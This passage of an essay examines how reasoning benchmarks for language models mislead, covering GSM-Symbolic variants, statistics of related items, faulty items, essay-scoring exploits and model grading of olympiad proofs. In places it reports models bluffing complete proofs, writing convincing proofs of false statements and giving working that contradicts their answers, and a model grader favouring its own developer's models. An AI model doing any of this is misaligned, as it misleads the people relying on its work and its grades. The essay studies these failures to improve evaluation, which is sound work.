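| Wording | Janet sells her ducks' eggs at $2 each, after taking three for breakfast and four for baking. The ducks lay 16 a day. | 18 |

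A solver that works the problem out should manage all three about equally well.

### From a drop in accuracy to a claim about reasoning

Some researchers argue that if a model's accuracy falls on variants of a problem, the model must have relied on something other than reasoning, such as steps it remembers from training. They say a solver that reasons gets its answer from the relations between the quantities. Variants keep those relations, so its accuracy shouldn't change. *GSM-Symbolic* builds this contrast between reasoning and remembering into its definition of logical reasoning, which requires logical steps towards a "novel" goal.

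The weak point is the claim that accuracy shouldn't change. That is true only of a solver that never slips, or of variants that are exactly as hard as the originals. Several other things can lower a model's score on the variants:

| Rival explanation | How a tester can check it |
|---|---|
| Chance, since a model that sometimes slips will do better on some sets than on others | Estimate the uncertainty, allowing for the fact that variants of one problem are related |
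| Harder arithmetic, because the new numbers are larger | Match the size of the numbers, or let the model calculate with code |
| Sensitivity to the layout of the prompt | Repeat the comparison with other layouts |
| Faulty variants, with an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key | Have people solve them |
| Memory of the originals | Compare with problems written after the model's training |

Memorization is a reason to distrust a model's score on the original problems, but it doesn't show that the model can't solve them, as the GSM1k results showed.

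Readers can also easily conclude too much when accuracy doesn't drop, since a model that has learned a problem's formula in training will solve all its numerical variants.

### One hundred problems in fifty versions

*GSM-Symbolic*, a paper by researchers mostly at Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K's test set into templates. Each template had a range for every number and conditions on the values, such as requiring an amount to divide evenly so that the answer is a whole number. Filling each template 50 times gave 5,000 variants. The researchers read ten variants of every template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They then tested 25 models, most of them small and open, showing each model eight worked examples before every question.

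The variants came in 50 sets of 100, with one version of every problem in each set. A model's accuracy differed noticeably from set to set. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original problems was above the middle of the model's scores on the 50 sets. GPT-4o, among the strongest models in the study, did only negligibly worse on the variants than on the originals.

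Accuracy stayed much closer to the original score when the researchers changed only the names than when they changed only the numbers, and it fell furthest when they changed both. Memorisation could explain this, since a remembered answer stays correct when only the names change, but not when the numbers do. But new numbers also change the arithmetic, which could lower accuracy too. If Janet's ducks lay 143 eggs, of which she uses 38 and 47, and each remaining egg sells for $16, the method is the same, but a model that had memorised nothing could still fail at the last step, 58 × 16.

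The study also made problems longer by adding clauses that required more steps. Accuracy fell and varied more as the number of clauses grew. Any solver that makes occasional mistakes would also become less accurate as problems got longer. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes four steps correctly 89% of the time and eight steps 78% of the time.

### What 5,000 related items are worth

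A model that misunderstands Janet's problem will probably fail many of its 50 versions, so the fiftieth version adds much less information than a new problem would. If a model solves 80% of the 5,000 items, treating each item as separate evidence gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, which is probably too small.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of unrelated items that would give the same precision:

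effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of items, *m* is the number from each template, and *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same template. If a model always passes or fails all versions of a problem together, *ρ* is 1. If its result on one version gives no hint about the others, *ρ* is 0. With an illustrative value of 0.5, the 5,000 variants come to

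5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 5,000 / 25.5 ≈ 196

At 80% accuracy, 196 unrelated items give a margin of about 5.6 points, five times the first figure.

Adding more variants of each problem would hardly help. A million versions of each would raise the effective sample size from 196 to 200, while doubling the number of templates would double it. The 400 correlation items all come from one template, so with the same *ρ* their effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 399 × 0.5), or about two.

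The wider margin applies when the score is used as a measure of grade-school mathematics in general, because another 100 problems might have been easier or harder. This matters less when comparing originals with variants, since both come from the same 100 problems. The score on the originals is the less certain of the two, because it rests on only one version of each problem. Under the same assumptions, luck alone could put that score about 5.5 points above or below the model's average over many versions. A drop of three or four points in one model is therefore poor evidence of a real difference between originals and variants.

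Luck could also account for most of the variation between sets. With 80% accuracy and a *ρ* of 0.5, the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 13 points, close to the gaps in *GSM-Symbolic*. The variation still shows that the models solved some versions of a problem and failed others. This means they don't reason perfectly, but a pupil who knows the method and makes careless mistakes would show the same pattern.

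### The re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 of the 25 models, all of them with public weights, and analysed the results with a mixed model. In simplified form, it is

log-odds of a correct answer = *b* + *e* + *v* × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original)

Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The term *b* is the language model's general level, and *e* is how easy the particular problem is. An original and its 50 variants share the same *e*, so the problem's difficulty affects both sides of the comparison equally, and *v* measures how the log-odds change from original to variant. "Mixed" refers to combining effects that are the same for every problem, such as *v*, with effects that differ from problem to problem, such as *e*.

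To see how uncertain *v* was, they drew 100 problems at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each problem with all its versions, and recalculated *v*. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. If nearly all the estimates point the same way, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop, even without a correction for testing 20 models at once. The team first used a simpler method, which flagged two more. If no model really did worse on the variants, we would expect about one false alarm among the 20, so at least some of the drops are probably real. The other 12 models may also have done worse, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a drop of several points.

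Most of the models did better on the originals than on the variants. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the originals, independently of the others, 21 or more of the 25 would do better only about once in 2,000 trials. But all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those were a little easier than their variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants, whether or not it had memorised anything.

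Długosz and colleagues found that the originals did have smaller numbers, although the first study had reported no significant increase in the range of the numbers. They measured a problem's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers it gives in digits. Janet's problem contains 16 and 2, so its load is about 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. With 160 eggs at $20 each, the load would be 3.5. When they added load to the analysis, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They argue that slips with large numbers shouldn't count as reasoning errors. That is sensible if the test is meant to measure reasoning, though a test of grade-school mathematics might well include arithmetic.

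They also tried four other layouts for the worked examples. One was a plain rewording, and another used the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two had the model write a short Python function, which a computer ran. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of these layouts.

The remaining three models behaved differently. Microsoft's phi-2 still did worse on variants in both ordinary-language layouts, but not when it wrote code, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. Google's gemma-2b recovered when the layout had headings, perhaps because listing the quantities helped it keep track of what each number referred to. Phi-3.5-mini's drop with one of the code layouts was barely significant (*p* = 0.0495, against a threshold of 0.05).

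A drop in accuracy on the variants can disappear in a new layout because the model does worse overall. Llama 3 8B did much worse with the new ordinary-language layouts and often returned an empty answer, so it had less accuracy left to lose. Remembered patterns remain the best explanation for two of the eight models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, which did significantly worse on the variants only in the original layout and were largely unaffected by the size of the numbers. Długosz and colleagues offer all these diagnoses as hypotheses because they examined only the models' answers, not their internal workings.

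Their results undermine the claim that a drop on variants shows a general lack of reasoning, but they don't show that the drop wasn't real. Neither study provides much evidence about current systems. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the team left out newer ones to repeat the original comparison.

### Longer puzzles and impossible ones

A tester can change a puzzle's size and keep its method, instead of changing the numbers in a story. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study, did this with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The reasoning models of the time solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The study treated this as a limit on their reasoning, but critics soon replied that part of the difficulty came from the test.

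One of their objections was that the models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for *n* discs has 2^*n* − 1 moves. The table is calculated for a solver that uses about ten tokens per move and gets 99.9% of moves right, with errors occurring at random.

| Discs | Moves | Length in tokens | Chance of a list without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
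| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, so on these assumptions even a model that could solve the puzzle would have failed at 13 discs. The token limit would then be a source of construct-irrelevant difficulty. But the models were already failing at around ten discs, where the full list of moves fits within the limit several times over. The last column suggests that occasional mistakes could also cause failures. A single wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, so a solver that averages one mistake per thousand moves would fail most ten-disc puzzles.

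Those failures are relevant if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure without error. If it is meant to measure whether a model knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the test could accept a short program that prints the moves, and the model would not need to list a thousand of them. The models did no better when they were given the procedure, which is consistent with their having trouble carrying it out.

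The other objection, that some of the puzzles had no solution, was more damaging. In the study's river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without anyone being left with a member of another pair while their own partner is elsewhere. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The test included such cases and scored the models as failing them, when the right answer was that no solution exists. But the models also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings. Removing the impossible cases would have made the test fairer, but the models would still have failed a puzzle that can be solved.

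### Questions with a wrong answer key

Ordinary benchmarks also contain invalid items, where a solver can reason correctly and still be marked wrong because the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong, or the marking program rejects a correct answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite an earlier estimate that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. For their own analysis, they used labels from a revised edition of GSM8K, which marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or nearly 9%.

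Having 5% invalid items matters little while models fail half the test, but it matters a great deal when scores are near the top. Suppose model A solves 99% of the valid items and gets no credit on the invalid ones. It scores 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%, and more than four-fifths of its apparent errors come from the invalid items. Model B solves only 97% of the valid items but matches the faulty key on half of the invalid ones, perhaps because it misreads questions in the same way as their writer or has seen the key. B scores 94.7% and ranks above A.

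Something like this can reorder a real leaderboard. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it.

Checking thousands of items by hand is expensive, so they looked for statistical signs of a bad one. Their starting point is the usual assumption that a model's total score is a fair summary of its ability. If so, the chance that model *i* answers item *j* correctly follows the Rasch model, a standard formula in test theory:

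P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − z_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and z_j is the item's difficulty. A more able model is then more likely to answer any given item correctly, so success on any item should correlate with a high total score. Items that strong models fail and weak ones pass break this pattern and should be flagged for expert review. In the best case among nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged items that experts reviewed were flawed.

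The assumption of a single ability is also the method's weakness, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, because an item that calls for a different skill can look faulty. If the lottery question were mixed in with the 400 correlation items, a model that always says correlation isn't causation would get the 400 right and the lottery question wrong, while a weaker model that guesses would get the lottery question right half the time. The lottery question would then be the statistical outlier, and a careless clean-up would delete it, even though it is the only item in the set that tests whether a solver can choose the right argument.

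Templates copy an ambiguous question or a wrong formula into every variant, just as they copy cues. Calculating the answers by computer prevents only arithmetic errors.

### Rewording counting problems

Newer generators start from a formal description of the problem, so a tester can change the English and be sure that the mathematics stays the same. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems about counting arrangements. One of its examples has seven different books, including two on mathematics and one on physics. The solver has to count the ways to choose five books and put them in a row so that the row includes the mathematics and physics books, the two mathematics books are side by side, and both are to the left of the physics book.

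There are 6 ways to choose the other two books from the remaining four. If the mathematics books count as one block, there are four things to arrange, which gives 24 orders. The books inside the block can stand in two orders, making 48. The block is to the left of the physics book in half of these, or 24, so the answer is 6 × 24 = 144. A program turns the formal description into English, piece by piece, and a separate solver calculates the exact answer.

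Zhou and colleagues tested 11 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5. Rewording the same problem changed accuracy somewhat, more in the less capable models and less in GPT-5.5. Changing the structure had a clearer effect. Accuracy fell predictably as problems involved more objects, more conditions or longer chains of operations, and all the models did worse when some of the objects were identical or their order mattered. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from the mathematics, at least for the strongest of these models, and we can't infer from a model's sensitivity to wording in 2024 how its successors will behave.

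Models in the evaluation could write at most 4,096 tokens, and a missing final number counted as an error. A reasoning model that reached the limit while still listing cases would have been marked wrong on a problem it might have solved, and this would happen most often on the longest problems. Some of the decline in accuracy with complexity may come from that limit.

### Getting every version right

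An average score can hide variation between versions of the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November, presents this variation as its main result. Its questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

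The team tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that the paper calls family pass^4. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family of four questions on this measure only if it answers every question correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total.

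That rule is severe, which affects how the drop should be interpreted. If a solver's errors fall at random and its single-attempt accuracy is *a*, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right is *a*^16.

| Single-attempt accuracy | Chance of 16 correct answers, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 96% | 52% |
| 97% | 61% |
| 98% | 72% |

The measured average of 85.8% is well above all three, so the models' errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, had a single-attempt accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors were independent, it would have scored about 70%, but it scored 92.4%. The remaining 7.6% is about ten of the 136 families. If all its errors were in those ten, it answered incorrectly about 30% of the time in them.

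So Astra's result on the test's strictest score is better than "it fails one easy family in thirteen" suggests, because the model was dependable on most kinds of question and erratic on a few. Someone who wants to use it needs to know which few, and a single percentage doesn't show that. Because the failures are concentrated in a few families, the score's precision also depends more on the 136 families than on the 544 questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the benchmark's margins of error come from resampling whole families, the same precaution that Długosz and colleagues took with their 100 problems.

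The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions. The team kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. Choosing questions this way is good for finding weak spots, but the resulting scores are a poor estimate of how often models fail in daily use. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on the seeds in a single attempt, less than the best models scored on the full set of questions.

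Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception rather than to drawing conclusions. Rojas reports that the two largest groups of errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Of the 544 questions, 316 include pictures. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model that misreads the sign can follow the instruction correctly and still give the wrong answer. Longer reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text and symbols, as one would expect if models make the mistake before they start reasoning.

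Those errors count in full when the claim is about how far people can rely on a model with everyday questions. In a test of reasoning, though, the difficulty of reading a picture is unrelated to the skill being measured, like dense prose in a chemistry test. The text-only families, with their results reported separately, would be better evidence about reasoning.

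## How scoring rewards the form of an argument

Most of the problems in the last two sections have short answers that a program can check. The garden-centre item needs a written explanation, which avoids the cues in multiple-choice options. Whether the explanation shows that the solver has thought about the question depends on the marking. Suppose the tester gives one mark each for answering no, stating that correlation isn't causation, naming a third factor and saying how it could raise both figures. These are the steps of the argument template, so a solver can earn all four marks by giving the stock reply.

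### Essays prepared in advance

Examiners faced this problem with human candidates before it arose with language models. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), has asked candidates to write two kinds of essay, one taking a position on an issue and one criticising a short argument. Some candidates use shell language, stock wording that gives an essay its structure and suits almost any topic, such as "the author's conclusion rests on several unsupported assumptions".

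Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, ran a program for detecting shell language on more than 200,000 GRE essays. They checked its results against the judgement of two scoring experts, then used it to choose essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. The rescored essays did get lower marks than before, but this suggests that the original scoring was generally lenient, not that it rewarded stock phrases. The result is reassuring about wording but less so about memorised arguments, which a candidate can put into fresh words.

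Some candidates memorise nearly the whole essay. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an essay from the internet with four blanks. The essay opens by lamenting a "colossal upsurge in the number of people believing" a claim, disagrees with the claim, and ends by praising the benefits of whatever fills the last blank. The candidate fills in the blanks during the exam, much as a generator fills the slots in a template.

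The team built a detector for the Pearson Test of English, an exam that uses automated scoring. The detector compares each essay with a list of known templates and with the wording of the question, then counts the remaining words, which the candidate presumably wrote. After training on 213 essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays in a test set and none of the 51 others, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 58%. Because only 51 essays could have produced false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

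People also find templates hard to recognise. Two raters each read the same 4,000 essays and agreed on whether the candidate had used a template for 77% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.446 out of 1. Samant and colleagues explain that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they see it, and recognise it only after reading nearly the same words several times. Likewise, a single reply about household income to the correlation item looks like thought, and a marker would need to read many such replies to suspect a template.

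After Pearson released the detector, the share of essays it caught fell steadily as candidates moved to new templates, though each update raised the share again for a while. More online videos now tell candidates that a template won't earn a high score unless they also address the question.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into pages of nonsense. One essay begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 such essays to a GRE practice website, where an ETS program called e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Sixteen got a 6, and none scored below 4.

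Programs like e-rater didn't judge whether an essay made sense. They measured features that tend to go with good writing, such as length and vocabulary, and combined them in a weighted sum:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ + …

Each *f* is a feature, and the weights *b* are those that best reproduce the marks human readers gave to a large set of essays. The people who wrote those essays were mostly trying to make sense, so longer essays with wider vocabularies tended to have better content. That correlation doesn't hold for BABEL's essays. Perelman compares scoring essays this way to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, which usually works but fails when someone buys books without reading them.

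ETS confirmed the weakness on a larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, collected 106,239 BABEL essays and found that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. They then trained a classifier that separated BABEL essays from real ones without error. Of 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged only 90, and human readers had given all but one of those a 1 or no valid score.

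Perelman replied that this solved a nonexistent problem, since no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room, and that e-rater would still reward people who learned to write in a similar way. Cahill and colleagues point out that in exams such as the GRE, an essay goes to more human readers when e-rater's score differs greatly from the first human reader's. BABEL's high marks came from a practice site without that safeguard. For research on language models, these engines are also only of historical interest, because a model that grades an essay today can take its meaning into account.

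### Marking only the last line

Benchmarks that check only the final number can give full marks for wrong reasoning. In Janet's egg problem, a solver who adds the 16 eggs to the $2 price gets 18, which is the right answer. New numbers would usually expose that mistake, but they wouldn't expose a solver who finds the right answer by trying a few cases and guessing the rest.

A problem from the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad shows how much a correct guess can leave out. It asks for every positive integer *k* such that

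(1 / (*n* + 1)) × Σ C(*n*, *i*)^*k*, summed over *i* from 0 to *n*,

is a whole number for every positive integer *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. With *n* = 2, the expression is (2^*k* + 2) / 3, which is a whole number only when *k* is even. A solver can then try *k* = 2 and *k* = 4 with a few small values of *n*, see that they work, and answer "all even numbers". That is correct, and an answer-only test would give it full marks. But most of the work lies in proving that every even *k* works for every *n*, and the solver hasn't started on it.

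Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave all six problems from that olympiad to 11 reasoning models. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts, all with a background in national olympiad teams or their selection, graded the written solutions out of 7, with two experts on each problem. On the problem about even numbers, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. These were the best average totals out of 42:

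| Model | Points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| Each of the other seven models | 2.0 or less |

The AIME, an earlier round of the same competition, asks only for numerical answers, and leading models of the time did about as well on it as top human competitors. In the olympiad, almost every attempt included a claim to have solved the problem. The most common errors were unjustified steps and faulty logic, and models often generalized patterns from small cases without proof. Petrov and colleagues trace some of this behavior to training that rewards a final answer in a box. One model, QwQ, found that all even numbers satisfied the condition and then put only 2 in its box.

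The olympiad is also harder than the AIME, so some of the gap between the two results would remain even if graders marked proofs in both contests. Three of the four best models came out after the problems were public, which could have raised their scores, but the scores were still low.

### Proofs in 2026

The result no longer describes what models can do. *MathArena*, an evaluation platform run largely by the same research groups, reports in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 US olympiad. In July 2026, two Chinese companies reported full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. The best AI score the year before was 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

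Answer-only scores still don't show reliably which models write good proofs:

| Model | Final-answer problems | Proofs, 2026 US olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than DeepSeek-v4-Pro on final answers but almost 14 points worse on proofs. The olympiad has only six problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that its proof contests are too small to rank models reliably. The choice of problems less easily explains a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which is nearly nine points out of 42.

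Correct proofs also differ in how easy they are to read. The human judges found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than other models'. Qwen3.5-397B's proofs often left out important details, and GLM 5's were long and hard to parse. A correctness score doesn't reflect these differences unless the omissions are serious enough to leave a gap in the proof.

The same platform takes statements from recent research papers, alters them to make them false, and asks models to prove them. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 passed 37.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5%. A model that fails has written what looks like a proof of a false statement, and a grader who judged only by form would wrongly accept it.

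### What a model grader does

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use a language model to grade solutions. The model receives the problem and the solution, sometimes with a reference solution and a rubric, which is a list of what earns each point. For example, the first point on one 2025 olympiad problem was for a formula for each digit of a number. The model returns a mark, usually from 0 to 7 for an olympiad proof, and often a list of errors.

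In an early test of models as graders, Petrov and colleagues gave three models a rubric, a correct solution and an example of grading. Two gave far too many points. The experts gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. The third model, o4-mini, gave scores much closer to the experts' but favoured solutions from models made by OpenAI, its own developer.

To say how good a grader is, a tester needs a measure of agreement that allows for chance. In the 200 olympiad proofs that Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used to compare graders, experts had failed 71.5%. A grader that failed everything would therefore agree with them 71.5% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

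κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the grader passed the same number of proofs but chose them at random. Grayzel's best grader, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts on 87.5% of the proofs. Chance agreement would be about 56%, so κ is (0.875 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.72, compared with 0 for the grader that fails everything.

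For marks from 0 to 7, researchers often use a weighted measure of agreement, in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. A six-point difference therefore counts 36 times as much as a one-point difference.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, applied this measure to 48 solutions to the 2025 US olympiad. They had created these by adding errors to correct solutions, chosen so that the errors should lower the score by a known number of points.

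| Grader | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two experts compared with each other | 0.76 |
| Models with a reference solution and rubric | Below 0.70 |
| Models with only the problem and the solution | 0.53 at most |

Without a reference solution, the grader has to solve the problem itself before judging an attempt. The experts are a better benchmark than a perfect score of 1, since even they gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 85% of the time. The 48 proofs with carefully hidden mistakes are also a harder test than a typical batch, in which many attempts fail in obvious ways.

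Grayzel's graders, which all had a reference solution, agreed with the experts 80% to 88% of the time when they marked ordinary model-written proofs as pass or fail. Their kappas ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa was 0.68, and it cost about a hundred times as much as GPT-OSS-120B.

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports much closer agreement between model and human graders on the 2026 US olympiad, where a jury of three models graded the proofs before people reviewed them. The jury gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 46.4%, and the reviewers gave them 47.0%. Grading alone, GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. Because the reviewers were checking proofs the jury had already graded, their marks may be closer to the jury's than independent marks would have been.

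Automated graders can be misled by the form of an answer, and adding more of them doesn't always help. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from Nvidia's Nemotron models and entered in the 2026 IMO. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own graders and a separate jury of models both put the total at about 32, and both gave too much credit to the same two proofs. An error of two points is small, but if graders share a weakness, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

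### Stricter rules and formal checks

A stricter passing rule can reduce undeserved passes, but it can also reject more good proofs. When Grayzel required all three models to pass a proof, about one pass in seven was still wrong, compared with one in four under a majority vote. The stricter rule passed 78% of the proofs that experts had passed, compared with 91% for the majority vote.

The rubric can also be stricter. For the 2026 IMO problems, *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) uses a standard that gives 7 for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacks a proof. Under that rule, the Nemotron system's official score of 30 would fall to 28, because it would lose two single points of partial credit. This prevents a solver from earning marks for an incomplete proof that is set out in the expected way. It also gives the same score to a solver who was one lemma short and one who wrote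 nothing useful, so it measures finished proofs better than progress.

When a solver writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, so the grader doesn't have to judge whether the proof is valid. The formal version must still match the problem and the written argument. *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines ordinary mathematical writing with Lean, adds a model to check this. If the written solution contains an argument missing from the formal proof, the system counts the solution as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted the formal part.

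The garden-centre item can't be checked formally, but a better rubric would help. For the lottery version, the rubric could require the solver to say that a random draw chose the winners and to explain why that rules out income. The stock reply would then lose marks on that version. A rubric that required only a verdict, a principle and a third factor might give it some credit on both versions.

### Scoring the steps

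Another fix is to mark each step of the working as well as the answer. In Janet's problem, the steps would be finding that nine eggs are left over and then multiplying nine by $2, so the solver who added 16 and 2 would get no credit for the working. Marking each step would also show where a solver went wrong, which a single mark for the answer can't do.

A step scorer has to handle good solutions that take an unexpected route or leave out easy steps. If it checks for a fixed list of steps, it rewards solvers for writing out the standard method, and the list becomes another argument template. Ospanov and colleagues tried two existing step scorers on a related task, picking the best of 16 gradings of the same proof. Across four grading models, the scorers' picks agreed with the experts more than a majority vote did in two of eight comparisons and less in five. Both scorers were small, older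 models, and they were judging gradings instead of proofs, so the result is weak evidence of what a strong step scorer could do.

A deeper objection is that the written steps may not have produced the answer. A model can recall an answer and then write plausible working that leads to it. The working can also contradict the answer, as when the models that Gu and colleagues trained wrote that a question lacked necessary information and then answered it anyway. Even when experts grade full proofs, they usually see only a finished write-up. Petrov and colleagues, for example, removed the models' longer reasoning before passing the solutions to the graders.

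How the model found a proof doesn't matter if the claim is only that the proof is correct. Mathematicians also tidy up their proofs, and nobody marks them down for first guessing the result from a picture. It does matter if the claim is that the model worked the problem out. Good written steps are only indirect evidence of that process, which is what Messick's substantive aspect of validity concerns.

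A tester can look for more direct evidence by changing a step and letting the model continue from there. Suppose the model writes that Janet has nine eggs left, and the tester changes nine to eight. A model that relies on that line should answer $16. If it still answers $18, either the answer didn't depend on the line or the model corrected the mistake. The tester would have to read the rest of the working to find out which.

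## What design and performance tasks ask for and reveal

A tester can ask a solver for work that depends on an idea instead of an explanation of it. In a performance task, the solver produces work such as a proof, a program or an analysis, and the marker judges the product or the process behind it. A design task is a performance task in which the solver must create something new that meets stated requirements. Several solutions may be acceptable, and the solver has to work out how to reach one. Such tasks take a long time to write and mark, so a tester can use only a few and needs to know beforehand what each one should show.

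### From a claim to a task

Evidence-centred design is a method for planning a test as an argument before writing any questions. *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) takes the method's outline from Messick. The tester first decides which ability to assess, then what behaviour would reveal it, and then what task would bring out that behaviour.

They compare the tester's problem to a trial for car theft. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after someone stole one. This supports the charge, but a friend may have lent the defendant a different red car. A right answer on a reasoning test has the same weakness as evidence. The solver may have reasoned, but may also have guessed, picked up on a cue in the wording or remembered the problem. A good task makes as many of these other explanations as possible unlikely.

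Mislevy and Riconscente call the main parts of the plan "models", in a sense unrelated to language models. The student model lists the abilities the tester wants to know about. The evidence model sets the rules for marking the work and turning the marks into a judgement about those abilities. The task model describes what solvers receive, what they may use and what they have to produce. The method also suits work very different from a written exam, and *Design and Discovery in Educational Assessment* includes open-ended simulations and role play among the method's uses.

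Every task also calls on skills that the tester doesn't mean to measure. The plan lists these separately, so that the tester can decide whether to assume them, measure them too or make them unnecessary. If the test isn't meant to measure memory for formulas, the tester can hand out a formula sheet. Otherwise a solver might fail for lack of a formula, a problem called construct-irrelevant difficulty.

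The method doesn't always favour open tasks, because a well-defined problem gives better evidence of how someone carries out a procedure, although it can't show how they would have framed the problem. An ill-defined problem shows the framing, but a solver who starts badly may never reach the part that needs the procedure. In the earlier formula, a solver's score was the chance *s* of choosing the right pattern times the chance *e* of carrying it out. A templated test measures only *e*. A design task also tests *s*, but if the solver chooses the wrong pattern, the tester learns little about *e*.

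Mislevy and Riconscente recommend testing whether someone can choose a strategy by giving them a problem that allows several strategies. The tester then watches whether the solver picks one for a good reason and whether the solver notices when it starts to fail.

### A study of a tutoring programme

The correlation item can become a task of this kind:

> A council pays for after-school maths tutoring. Pupils who attended last year scored higher in the summer test than pupils who didn't. The council wants to know whether the tutoring raises scores, and it has £60,000 for a study. A year's tutoring costs £300 per pupil, and each test costs £10 per pupil. Six hundred pupils have applied for next year. Plan the study.

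The stock reply is still correct. Last year's figures don't show that tutoring works, because keener pupils may be more likely to sign up and also do better in tests. But this now only explains why a study is needed, and a solver who stops there hasn't planned one.

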